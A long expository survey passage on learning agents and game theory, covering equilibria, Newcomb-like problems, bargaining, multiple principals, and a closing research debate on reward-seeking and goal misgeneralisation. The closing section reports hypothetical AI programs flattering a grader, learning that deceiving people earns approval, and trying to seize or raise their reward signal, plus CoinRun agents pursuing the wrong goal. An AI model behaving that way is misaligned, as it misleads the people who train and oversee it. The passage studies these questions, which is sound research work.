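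Here $a_t$ is the agent's action in round $t$ and $b_t$ is the others' actions. A no-regret rule drives average regret per round to zero over time. Multiplicative weights, for example, adds up what each action would have earned so far and samples an action from a softmax over the totals. If every agent uses a no-regret rule, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

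The game of chicken illustrates the parent concept, correlated equilibrium. Two drivers earn 6 each if both swerve and nothing if both go straight. If only one goes straight, that driver earns 7 and the other earns 2. Suppose a mediator privately tells each driver what to do. Half the time it tells both to swerve, and otherwise it tells one, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so obeying earns 7 and swerving would earn 6. A driver told to swerve infers that the other will swerve with probability two-thirds, so either action earns 14/3 on average. Neither can gain by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The drivers' combined payoff averages 10.5, compared with at most 9.33 in any Nash equilibrium.

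Learning programs can correlate their actions without a mediator because they all respond to the same history of play. An observer could mistake this correlation for an agreement, and the same problem arises with programs that set prices.

A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by committing to one fixed action before it hears its recommendation. Agents can meet this condition while wasting money in every round. Take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays both players 0.3, and each player may also throw away 0.1 in any round. Suppose two programs move through rock, paper and scissors in step, so that they always tie, and throw away 0.1 every time. Each earns 0.2 per round. If one program instead always played rock and kept the money, it would tie, win and lose equally often and earn an average of only 0.1. So neither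 program has any regret, although each could earn 0.1 more per round by making the same moves and keeping the money, whatever the other did.

Multiplicative weights would not end up there, since the running total for "rock and waste 0.1" falls steadily further behind the total for "rock". But absence of regret alone does not guarantee this. Some rules satisfy a stricter test, under which an agent could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, and these do lead to correlated equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, the most favourable case, each agent's average play under any no-regret rule approaches an equilibrium strategy. But under multiplicative weights, the current policy can spiral away from equilibrium while the average converges. An analyst who uses equilibrium to explain such a program has to say whether the explanation covers the current policy or the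 average.

### Why no simple rule reaches equilibrium in every game

Learning agents usually have no access to one another's rewards. A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied uncoupled rules that are deterministic, run in continuous time and respond only to the current state of play. In 2003 they proved that no such rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. Together, the agents have enough information to calculate the equilibrium, but no single agent does.

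Memory and randomness change the result. In 2006 the same two economists showed that agents that remember the last two rounds can find a deterministic equilibrium in any game that has one. An agent repeats its action if every agent played the same action in both rounds and its own action is a best response to the others. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The agents reach the equilibrium by chance, which can take an extremely long time in a large game.

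*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that agents not know one another's payoffs, but still assumed deterministic rules without memory. Its example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of possible strategies. Because the loop has a hole and the space does not, no continuous process can draw every starting point onto the loop in a stable way. The result extends to approximate equilibria in a family of similar games, with an error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

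However, the original example depends on an exact coincidence among the payoffs, and the theorem uses a demanding definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that in games without such coincidences, a rule that picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it will converge. But the agents must calculate the equilibrium first, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge has a similar defect, but they have not proved it.

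These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all games, but they do not measure how often learning fails. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that when games have many players and comparatively few actions each, a simple random learning rule reaches a deterministic equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of the games that have one. Learning also tends to work in potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff. A claim that agents will eventually reach equilibrium therefore needs to be justified for the particular game and learning rule.

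### Which equilibrium noisy learners reach

The stag hunt is a potential game, and learners often do reach an equilibrium in it. The open question is which one. Suppose one agent at a time, picked at random, reconsiders its action and makes a softmax choice based on what the other is currently doing. We can calculate exactly how much time the pair spends in each situation in the long run:

| Temperature | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | One of each |
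|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 81% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | Under 1% |

As the noise falls, the pair spends nearly all its time in the hare equilibrium, where each agent's payoff is 3, rather than the stag equilibrium, where it is 4. This happens because agents make a mistake less often when they lose more by it. An agent loses 1 by abandoning stag while the other hunts it, but loses 3 by abandoning hare to hunt stag alone. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent leaves joint stag hunting in about 12 per cent of its turns but leaves joint hare hunting in only 0.25 per cent. Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning roughly that it is the better choice for an agent with no idea what the other will do.

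More training does not help, because the learners are already optimising. Garrido-Merchán lists remedies that bias the comparison, such as starting with optimistic estimates or ignoring a share of the worst results while the partner is still exploring. Short runs can also differ from the long-run figures. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent in a pair that hunts stag together switches away only about once in 22,000 turns, so a pair that starts by hunting stag could continue for an entire experiment.

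In repeated games, settings that have nothing to do with preferences can determine the outcome. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which two Q-learners repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated at high levels when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. With other combinations of these settings, they cooperated only moderately or always defected. An economist would expect the discount factor to matter, since patient players have more to lose from retaliation, but the learning rate does not appear in any utility function. Someone who knew the payoffs and the discount factor could therefore still fail to predict whether these programs would cooperate. The same may be true of programs that learn to set prices or to split money in the ultimatum game.

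### Environments that respond to the policy

Other agents may also use what they know about a program's policy to respond before the program acts. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the problem as a conflict between two principles that usually agree, dominance and expected utility.

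Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect given that one has chosen it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so taking both always yields $1,000 more, and the theory recommends taking both.

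Which decision theory a trained program appears to follow depends on what the predictor can predict. If the predictor foresees the action itself, including any random exploration, the program's one-box rounds average $990,000 and its two-box rounds average $11,000, so it learns to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports this kind of result for standard learners on a Newcomb-type problem, where they learned the action with the highest expected utility.

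Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that knows only the program's policy and cannot foresee which action the program will draw from it. They consider this more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise while others learn its probabilities from its code or past behaviour. In their version, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. If the program takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The averages are

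$$\text{one box: }10p,\qquad \text{both boxes: }5+10p,\qquad \text{whole policy: }5+5p$$

Under any given policy, the program earns 5 more in rounds where it takes both boxes than in rounds where it takes one. A Q-learner therefore shifts towards taking both, so p falls to 0 and its average reward falls to 5, whereas always taking one box would earn 10. Like a controlled experiment, the program's randomness measures the effect of changing one action while the policy stays the same, which is the effect causal decision theory considers. It cannot measure the effect of changing the policy. The basic policy-gradient update has the same defect because it also compares the returns of actions taken under a single policy.

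Bell and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful driving may well do better in the data, since it prevents accidents and makes trips only slightly longer. But once a whole fleet is known to drive carefully, other drivers may cut in front of it more often, making trips much longer than the data suggested. People have reportedly bullied timid automated cars in this way.

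### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent takes into account having made it. Bell and colleagues apply this idea to learning programs by treating the policy as the decision. A policy is ratifiable if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected return, given that the program follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. If the program always took one box, both boxes would contain money, and taking both would be worth 15 instead of 10.

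Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually takes its highest-valued actions almost all the time and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy converged but kept using an inferior action, accurate estimates would show that the action was inferior, and the learner would move away from it. Q-learning meets the accuracy condition if its usual convergence requirements hold, including continued exploration, and the environment responds smoothly to changes in the policy.

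A program that stops exploring can converge to more policies than one that keeps exploring. It can settle on always taking one box if it doesn't try taking both often enough to discover the difference in reward. In this case, it does better than it would have if it had discovered the difference.

A ratifiable policy is sometimes but not always optimal. In a game against a copy of itself, a program's policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratifiable policy is to defect, which earns 1, while a program that always cooperated with its copy would earn 3. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knows the policy, playing each move with equal probability is both ratifiable and optimal.

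Smooth environments always have a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not reach one. In Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1976, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be and waits there. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death knows only the man's probabilities and goes to each city with the same probability as he does. Escaping is worth 10 and meeting Death 0. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability p, Aleppo is worth 10(1−p) and Damascus is worth 10p. These are equal only at p = 0.5, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

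Consider a Q-learner in Death in Damascus that takes its higher-valued action except for occasional exploration. While it mostly stays in Damascus, Death is mostly there too, so its estimate for Damascus falls, and its rare trips to Aleppo go well. Eventually the learner switches to Aleppo, Death follows, and the process reverses. The only policy it could converge to is an even mix of the two cities, and it never mixes evenly, so it does not converge.

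This cycle resembles the one in matching pennies, but it lowers the learner's reward more. If the program takes its preferred action 95 per cent of the time, its average reward is 20 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.95, whichever city it currently prefers. Over the long run it may visit both cities equally often, as the even mixture would, and still earn less than a fifth of the mixture's reward, because Death responds to the current policy rather than the long-run average.

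Softmax learners can do better because they can mix. Bell and colleagues tested a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, so the best policy goes there two-thirds of the time. They ran at least 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling schedules. The learner reliably found the right mixture when its temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed when it cooled faster.

Slow cooling does not always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but learning pushes nearby policies away from it. They prove that the usual softmax learners almost certainly never settle there or anywhere else. They suspect the same of a more natural problem, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the program's probabilities, where a loss gives a reward of -10 and a win gives 1. In their simulations,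 a learner with a constant 1 per cent exploration rate swung between the three moves over longer and longer periods, but they have not proved that this would continue.

A learner can instead estimate the value of whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, a program that tried several values of p, the probability of taking one box, each for long enough to measure its average reward, would find that the average rises with p and would end up taking one box. Such learners behave as if they followed evidential decision theory, while Q-learners facing the same predictor behave as if they followed causal decision theory. Neither program needs to contain a decision theory, because the difference comes from whether training compares whole policies or individual actions.

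The source of the reward can matter as well. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. The agent and the overseer each have a decision theory. Suppose the overseer reasons evidentially and scores the agent's choice before anyone opens the opaque box. Taking one box then gets the higher score. An agent that reasons causally about its score will therefore take one box, because its choice causes the score.

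## Bargaining theory for agents, principals and values within one agent

Suppose two programs must divide a pie. Each names the share it will take, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. If one program always names 0.7, the other's best response is 0.3, and 0.7 is also the best response to 0.3, so this division is a Nash equilibrium. Every other division that uses up the whole pie is also an equilibrium, and learning might settle on any of them. Economists developed bargaining theory to narrow down which division to predict. Researchers have since applied it to separate learning agents, to one agent that serves several owners, and to the values that training may leave inside a single agent.

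### Nash's axioms and formula

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to two ingredients. One is the set S of utility pairs that the parties can reach by agreement, including agreements to draw lots. The other is the disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the utilities they get without a deal. He assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He did not model their offers and threats. He listed conditions that the outcome should satisfy, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states in their modern form:

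- Pareto optimality: no available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying a party's utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the agreement.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice stands.

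Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the agreement that solves

$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)\in S}\;(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)\qquad\text{with } u_1\ge d_1,\; u_2\ge d_2$$

The proof uses units in which disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the agreement with the largest product of utilities is worth 1 to each. No point of S can then lie above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, because some mixture of such a point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. S therefore fits inside a symmetric region bounded by this line. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the larger region, and contraction independence then makes it the solution for S.

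In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods such as a book, a pen and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. These gains don't show who did better, because the units of each utility function are arbitrary.

### One pie, three solutions

Two parties divide a pie, and both get utility 0 if they fail to agree. The first is risk neutral and has utility x for a share x. The second is risk averse and has utility √(1−x) for the rest. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their utilities, x√(1−x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1−x) = x, so the first party gets two-thirds of the pie.

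If a hundredth of the pie moves from the second party to the first, starting from an even split, the first party's utility rises by 2 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.51, while the second party's falls by only about 1 per cent, so the product of their utilities rises. Further transfers raise the product until the two percentages are equal, which happens when the first party has two-thirds of the pie. If the second party had been risk neutral, it would have received half.

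Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms. They replaced contraction independence with the requirement that a party should not lose when the set of agreements grows and the other party's best possible outcome stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this requirement. Suppose two departments share a robot and can mix its schedules at random. One schedule gives each department 75 points, another gives the first 100 and the second nothing, and a third does the reverse. The Nash solution is 75 each. An upgrade then adds a schedule worth 100 to the first department and 70 to the second. The product of their points rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the Nash solution moves to the new schedule and the second department loses 5 points, even though the upgrade removed no options.

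The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Each department's maximum is 100 both before and after the upgrade, so both departments go from 75 to about 77. For the pie, each party's largest possible utility is 1, so the solution sets x = √(1−x). This gives x² + x − 1 = 0 and a share of 0.618 for the first party. Risk aversion still reduces the second party's share, but by less than under the Nash solution.

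The egalitarian solution simply equalises the gains in utility. It gives the same division of this pie, but only because both parties have the same largest possible gain. Doubling the first party's utility function, which leaves its preferences unchanged, separates the two:

| Solution | What it does | First party's share | Share after doubling its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 0.667 | 0.667 |
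| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalises gains as fractions of the largest possible gain | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | Equalises the gains | 0.618 | 0.390 |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant. Kıbrıs's statement of the theorem includes scale invariance among its axioms, and the last column also shows this, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that the solution gives it up. Only the egalitarian solution depends on the units of utility, so it makes sense only if one can compare the parties' utilities.

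### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the negotiation process itself. The first party proposes a division of a pie, and the second accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the second party proposes, and they alternate until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the pie by a discount factor δ.

Rubinstein looked for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is a best response from every point in the negotiation onward, including points that the parties never reach. This excludes empty threats, such as a vow to refuse anything below 0.9. Let both parties be risk neutral, and let s be the share that a proposer keeps. A party that refuses becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δs to it now. The proposer therefore offers exactly δs and keeps the rest:

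$$s=1-\delta s,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

With δ = 0.9, the first mover gets 1/1.9, or about 0.526. With δ = 0.99 it gets 0.5025, and the advantage of moving first disappears as δ approaches 1. If the first mover has discount factor δ₁ and its opponent has δ₂, the first mover gets (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂). When the two factors are 0.9 and 0.8, the first mover gets 0.714 if it is the more patient party and only 0.357 if it is the less patient one.

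The same reasoning applies to the pie with the risk-averse party. If the risk-neutral party moves first, it gets (1−δ²)/(1−δ³), which is 0.701 at δ = 0.9 and approaches two-thirds, its share in the Nash solution, as δ approaches 1. Kıbrıs credits the general result to Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky in 1986. The general result justifies Nash's formula by a specific procedure as well as by a list of axioms.

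Changing the bargaining procedure can change the outcome. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both parties visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of rounds grows and the cost vanishes, the second mover gains the advantage, and the first mover gets δ/(1+δ), or 0.474 instead of 0.526. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties play a game with each other in every round without a deal, as a firm and a union might during a dispute. If the parties are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria, including some in which fully informed, rational parties delay an agreement.

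### What the ingredients stand for in a trained agent

Garrido-Merchán applies these terms to reinforcement learning. The set S contains the combinations of expected returns that the agents can achieve together, and the disagreement point is the return each agent gets if cooperation fails. The engineer always sets this point, if only by default. For example, it is 0 if an episode ends with neither a deal nor a reward. If the agents keep interacting after cooperation fails, their returns depend on what they then learn to do, so the engineer cannot treat the disagreement point as fixed.

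Bargaining theory and the training procedure differ most clearly in how they treat the scale of rewards. Doubling one program's rewards doesn't change the split of the pie under either the Nash solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But it makes a softmax learner explore less, as in the engine problem, so the program may learn to make different offers. If the engineer trains both programs to maximise the sum of their rewards, the one with doubled rewards gets the whole pie.

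The discount factor needs even more care. In Rubinstein's model, it measures how much of a payoff's value remains after a round of delay, but programs apply it to time steps, and engineers often choose it to keep the computation stable. If each proposal takes ten steps, a factor of 0.99 per step becomes about 0.90 per round. Many training environments also stop after a fixed number of rounds, which changes the predicted split. With δ = 0.9 and nothing for either side after the last round, the final proposer could demand everything, so the first mover should get 0.34 if the limit is ten rounds and 0.69 if it is eleven.

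Engineers sometimes replace discounting with a small penalty for each step. Rubinstein also solved this case. If the penalty per round is 0.01 for the first mover and 0.02 for the other party, the first mover takes the whole pie. If the penalties are reversed, the first mover gets 0.01. In theory, then, a difference that is easy to miss in a configuration file decides the entire division.

How reliable these predictions are depends on who does the calculating. If an engineer chooses the joint policy that maximises the product of the two programs' gains, the engineer has adopted the Nash solution as an objective, and the only thing left to test is whether the optimisation worked. If each program instead solves the alternating-offers game exactly and expects the other to do the same, Rubinstein's division follows from his theorem.

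For two programs that learn independently, the correspondence is only an analogy. Suppose that early in training one program happens to refuse every offer below 0.8, and its partner learns to offer 0.8. The first program then receives low offers only when its partner explores, so training has little chance to correct the refusals. The result is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on an empty threat, which subgame perfection excludes. Only experiments with trained negotiators can show how often this happens.

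### One agent with several principals

If a couple shares a household robot, or two companies share a security system, the owners are the agent's principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. They have to agree on a policy before the agent starts work. John Harsanyi proved that when the principals have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that when their beliefs differ, a policy with fixed weights may not be Pareto-optimal.

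In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour itself. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

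A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. It always halves the cake if Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, gives Alice all of it if her weight is higher, and gives Bob all of it if her weight is lower. At the two boundaries, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it all to the favoured person, but it still cannot favour Alice in one case and Bob in the other.

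Critch's theorem describes what the weights must do. The agent evaluates each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs, and it multiplies the principal's starting weight by the probability that those beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed:

$$w_j(t)\;\propto\;w_j(0)\,P_j(\text{observations up to } t\mid \text{actions so far})$$

Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5, and one gave the first observation a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities would move the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. In the cake example, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob as soon as the cake looks red. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it is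 worth 20.

The formula for the weights is Bayes' rule. The proof derives it from a single imaginary decision problem in which a hidden coin toss settles at the start whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utility function are correct. A policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals exactly when it is optimal in this problem for some bias of the coin. As the agent gathers evidence, it should update the probability of each side of the coin, and these probabilities are the weights. A principal who makes an accurate prediction therefore gains influence over the agent's goals, even when the prediction is unrelated to those goals.

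Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the idea on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. The agent first headed for goal 2. In a world where moves always succeed, each success multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so after eight successes the odds had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could not recover.

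This arrangement can be harsh on the losing principal. Desai and colleagues also simulated what that principal, the slippery-lake one, would expect at each stage. Based on its own beliefs, its prospects looked good until the agent turned, then collapsed. It would be tempted to end the cooperation, but it cannot do so in the model. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) left the case of principals who keep some control over the agent to future work.

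The referees raised further problems in the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. One pointed out that the agent knows both principals' models in advance and calculates its policy from them, which makes this planning under uncertainty and not reinforcement learning. Another doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient but lopsided one, and thought that principals might be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. These are reasonable objections to the practical proposal, but they do not affect the theorem's validity.

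Pareto optimality also does not determine the starting weights. As Critch notes, a robot that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal. The bargaining solutions can set the weights if the disagreement point is what each principal would get from an alternative, such as buying a separate robot. But each principal then has a reason to exaggerate how good its alternative is. The principals may also misreport their attitude to risk. Kıbrıs shows that a risk-averse party gains under the Nash solution by pretending to be risk neutral. In the pie example, the second party would get half instead of a third.

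Principals with the same beliefs can still differ in patience, which also shifts the balance between them over time. If two principals start with equal weights and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their rewards three periods ahead are multiplied by 0.729 and 0.125, so the more patient principal has 85 per cent of the weight in that period. A reward that depends only on the latest transition cannot reproduce this shift unless the state includes the time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) addresses the general problem.

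### Values as bargainers inside one agent

Critch suggests that the same mathematics might describe a single person. Someone who combined several outlooks this way, each with its own beliefs and goals, would shift towards certain goals as evidence came in. To that person, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

Proponents of shard theory, among them Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, hold that a trained agent's behavior is something like a bargain among whichever of its separate values, or "shards", are active at the time. Wentworth also models an agent as a committee of subagents, but their vetoes only block trades, whereas a bargain also settles how to share the gains.

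If the bargaining is meant literally, it predicts different behaviour from a single utility function over outcomes. Suppose a cleaning robot has one value for clean floors and another for a full battery, and the two values divide ten hours by the Nash solution. If a deadlock gives neither value any time, they get five hours each. If the robot's default after a deadlock is to clean for two hours and then switch off, the cleaning value gets six hours and the charging value four. The default changes the robot's behaviour even though the robot never carries it out, whereas an expected utility maximiser is unaffected by an option that it would not choose anyway.

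A coin toss provides another test. Suppose option A is worth 1 to the first value and 0 to the second, B is the reverse, and a deadlock is worth 0 to both. The product of the gains is 0 for either option, but 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a fair coin toss between them. An agent governed by this bargain would therefore strictly prefer the toss to either option. An expected utility maximiser cannot have this preference, because the expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of A and B. An experimenter would have to offer the toss as a separate option, since a softmax policy randomises between options anyway.

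People most often take shard theory to predict that behaviour will depend on cues, but this is weaker evidence against an ordinary utility function. For example, the robot might clean when it can see dirt and recharge when it can see the charger, even though both options are available each time. An ordinary utility function can include circumstances that affect behaviour, such as hunger and tiredness in a person deciding whether to eat or sleep. The robot's behaviour counts against such a function only if the cue affects neither the outcomes nor what the robot knows about them.

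Critics of the claim that shards make an agent incoherent reply that many influences, active at different times, can add up to coherent choice. One of those influences might be a habit of checking for wasted resources, which training would plausibly reinforce. The theorem about principals supports this reply. The frozen-lake agent served two goals and changed direction halfway, yet its policy was optimal for a single decision problem with one utility function and uncertainty about which goal would be rewarded.

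Bargaining can also produce coherence. If an agent's values reached one lasting agreement covering all their decisions, they could act like a single expected utility maximiser, like the pizza committee whose members agree on their trades in advance. So how the agent differs from one with a single utility function depends on whether its values bargain afresh each time or settle on a lasting policy, and shard theory does not specify which.

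It is also unclear what a deadlock would be inside a neural network. If several learned influences each contribute to every action's score, and the network takes the action with the highest total, the process is a weighted vote with no disagreement point and no agreements to keep. Researchers can look for such influences directly, as they have in a network trained to solve mazes, but finding several would not show that they bargain.

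## Training experiments on what policies pursue

A trained program may pursue its reward or something that usually accompanied it during training. To find out which, researchers in most experiments train a program in an environment where pursuing any of several goals earns the same reward, then move it to one where those goals require different actions.

### How a reward changes a policy

In the essay *Utility ≠ Reward*, adapted from a 2019 talk, Vladimir Mikulik distinguishes systems that have been optimised from systems that optimise. Manufacturers have optimised the bottle cap, but it doesn't pursue any goal. Evolution selected humans for replication, yet few people care about replication as such. If they did, many more would donate eggs or sperm. Mikulik uses "utility" loosely, for whatever goal a system pursues, and does not claim that trained agents are expected utility maximisers.

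Training normally uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions, and the policy picks each action without access to the reward. A policy could still contain a prediction of its reward and choose actions by that prediction, so Mikulik goes too far in inferring from this lack of access that the reward can't be the policy's objective. However, training would have to produce the prediction, and it isn't guaranteed to.

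Suppose a program is trained to find a coin by running left or right. It runs right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score is w₁ times a signal for the coin's position, plus w₂. The signal is 0.2 if the coin is on the right and −0.2 if it is on the left; it is weak because the coin is small and hard to see. The weight w₂ favours the right wherever the coin is. During training the coin is always on the right, so only running right earns a reward, and each policy-gradient update raises w₁ and w₂ in the ratio 0.2 to 1. By the time w₂ has risen from 0 to 4, w₁ has risen from 0 to 0.8, and the program runs right 98 per cent of the time. Neither weight represents the reward that produced it, and if the coin is now placed on the left, the program still runs right 98 per cent of the time.

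Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes two stronger claims about policy-gradient methods. The first is that agents trained this way will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever computations led to the rubbish going in the bin, and those were probably about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious motive to seize the button, because no update has strengthened a choice made for the button's sake.

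Turner also claims that a reward is a schedule of reinforcement that builds certain habits of computation, not a kind of utility function. Reward shaping supports this view, since engineers often help a program learn by adding rewards for intermediate progress that they do not value in itself. A designer can still use a reward to state a goal, which is all the reward hypothesis requires.

### The case for reward-seeking

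In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that gradient descent searches for policies with high reward, and that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. Suppose a grader wrongly prefers a flattering answer in 3 per cent of cases. A program that always gives the correct answer then receives an average reward of 0.97, while one that gives the answer it predicts the grader will prefer receives 1. The difference is small, but it consistently favours the second program over a long training run.

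Turner had anticipated this objection, arguing that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that coincides with it. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This argument holds only if reward and the other feature coincide perfectly. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that they seldom do when people supply the feedback, because an AI can almost always score slightly better by thinking about what the person will approve.

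Turner's better defence is that training can't reinforce behaviour the agent never tries. For example, a program rewarded for human approval might first learn to be honest, then realise that deceiving people would also earn approval and that the reward would make it more deceptive. If it already cares about honesty, it may avoid trying deception. Daniel Filan, who wrote this example to illustrate Turner's view, doubted it because training in a complicated environment also rewards trying new things. Wei Dai suggested that a curious agent that could see its reward as a number might try to raise that number, and training would reinforce the attempt.

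So the dispute depends on how often maximising reward differs from doing the task during training, and whether the program ever tries behaviour that earns more reward than doing the task. Both vary between systems. A table-based Q-learner that keeps trying every action will eventually find such behaviour, and a planner that takes its reward function as an input maximises reward by construction. Developers of training methods also look for ones that produce higher-scoring policies, so better methods may leave less room for mistaken goals.

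### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

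Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The two-weight program shows why this can help. On a level with the coin on the left, only running left earns a reward, so the update raises the weight on the coin's position and lowers the other. Rohin Shah and co-authors repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

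The number of coins an agent collects is poor evidence of what it pursues. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept running to the right after passing it.

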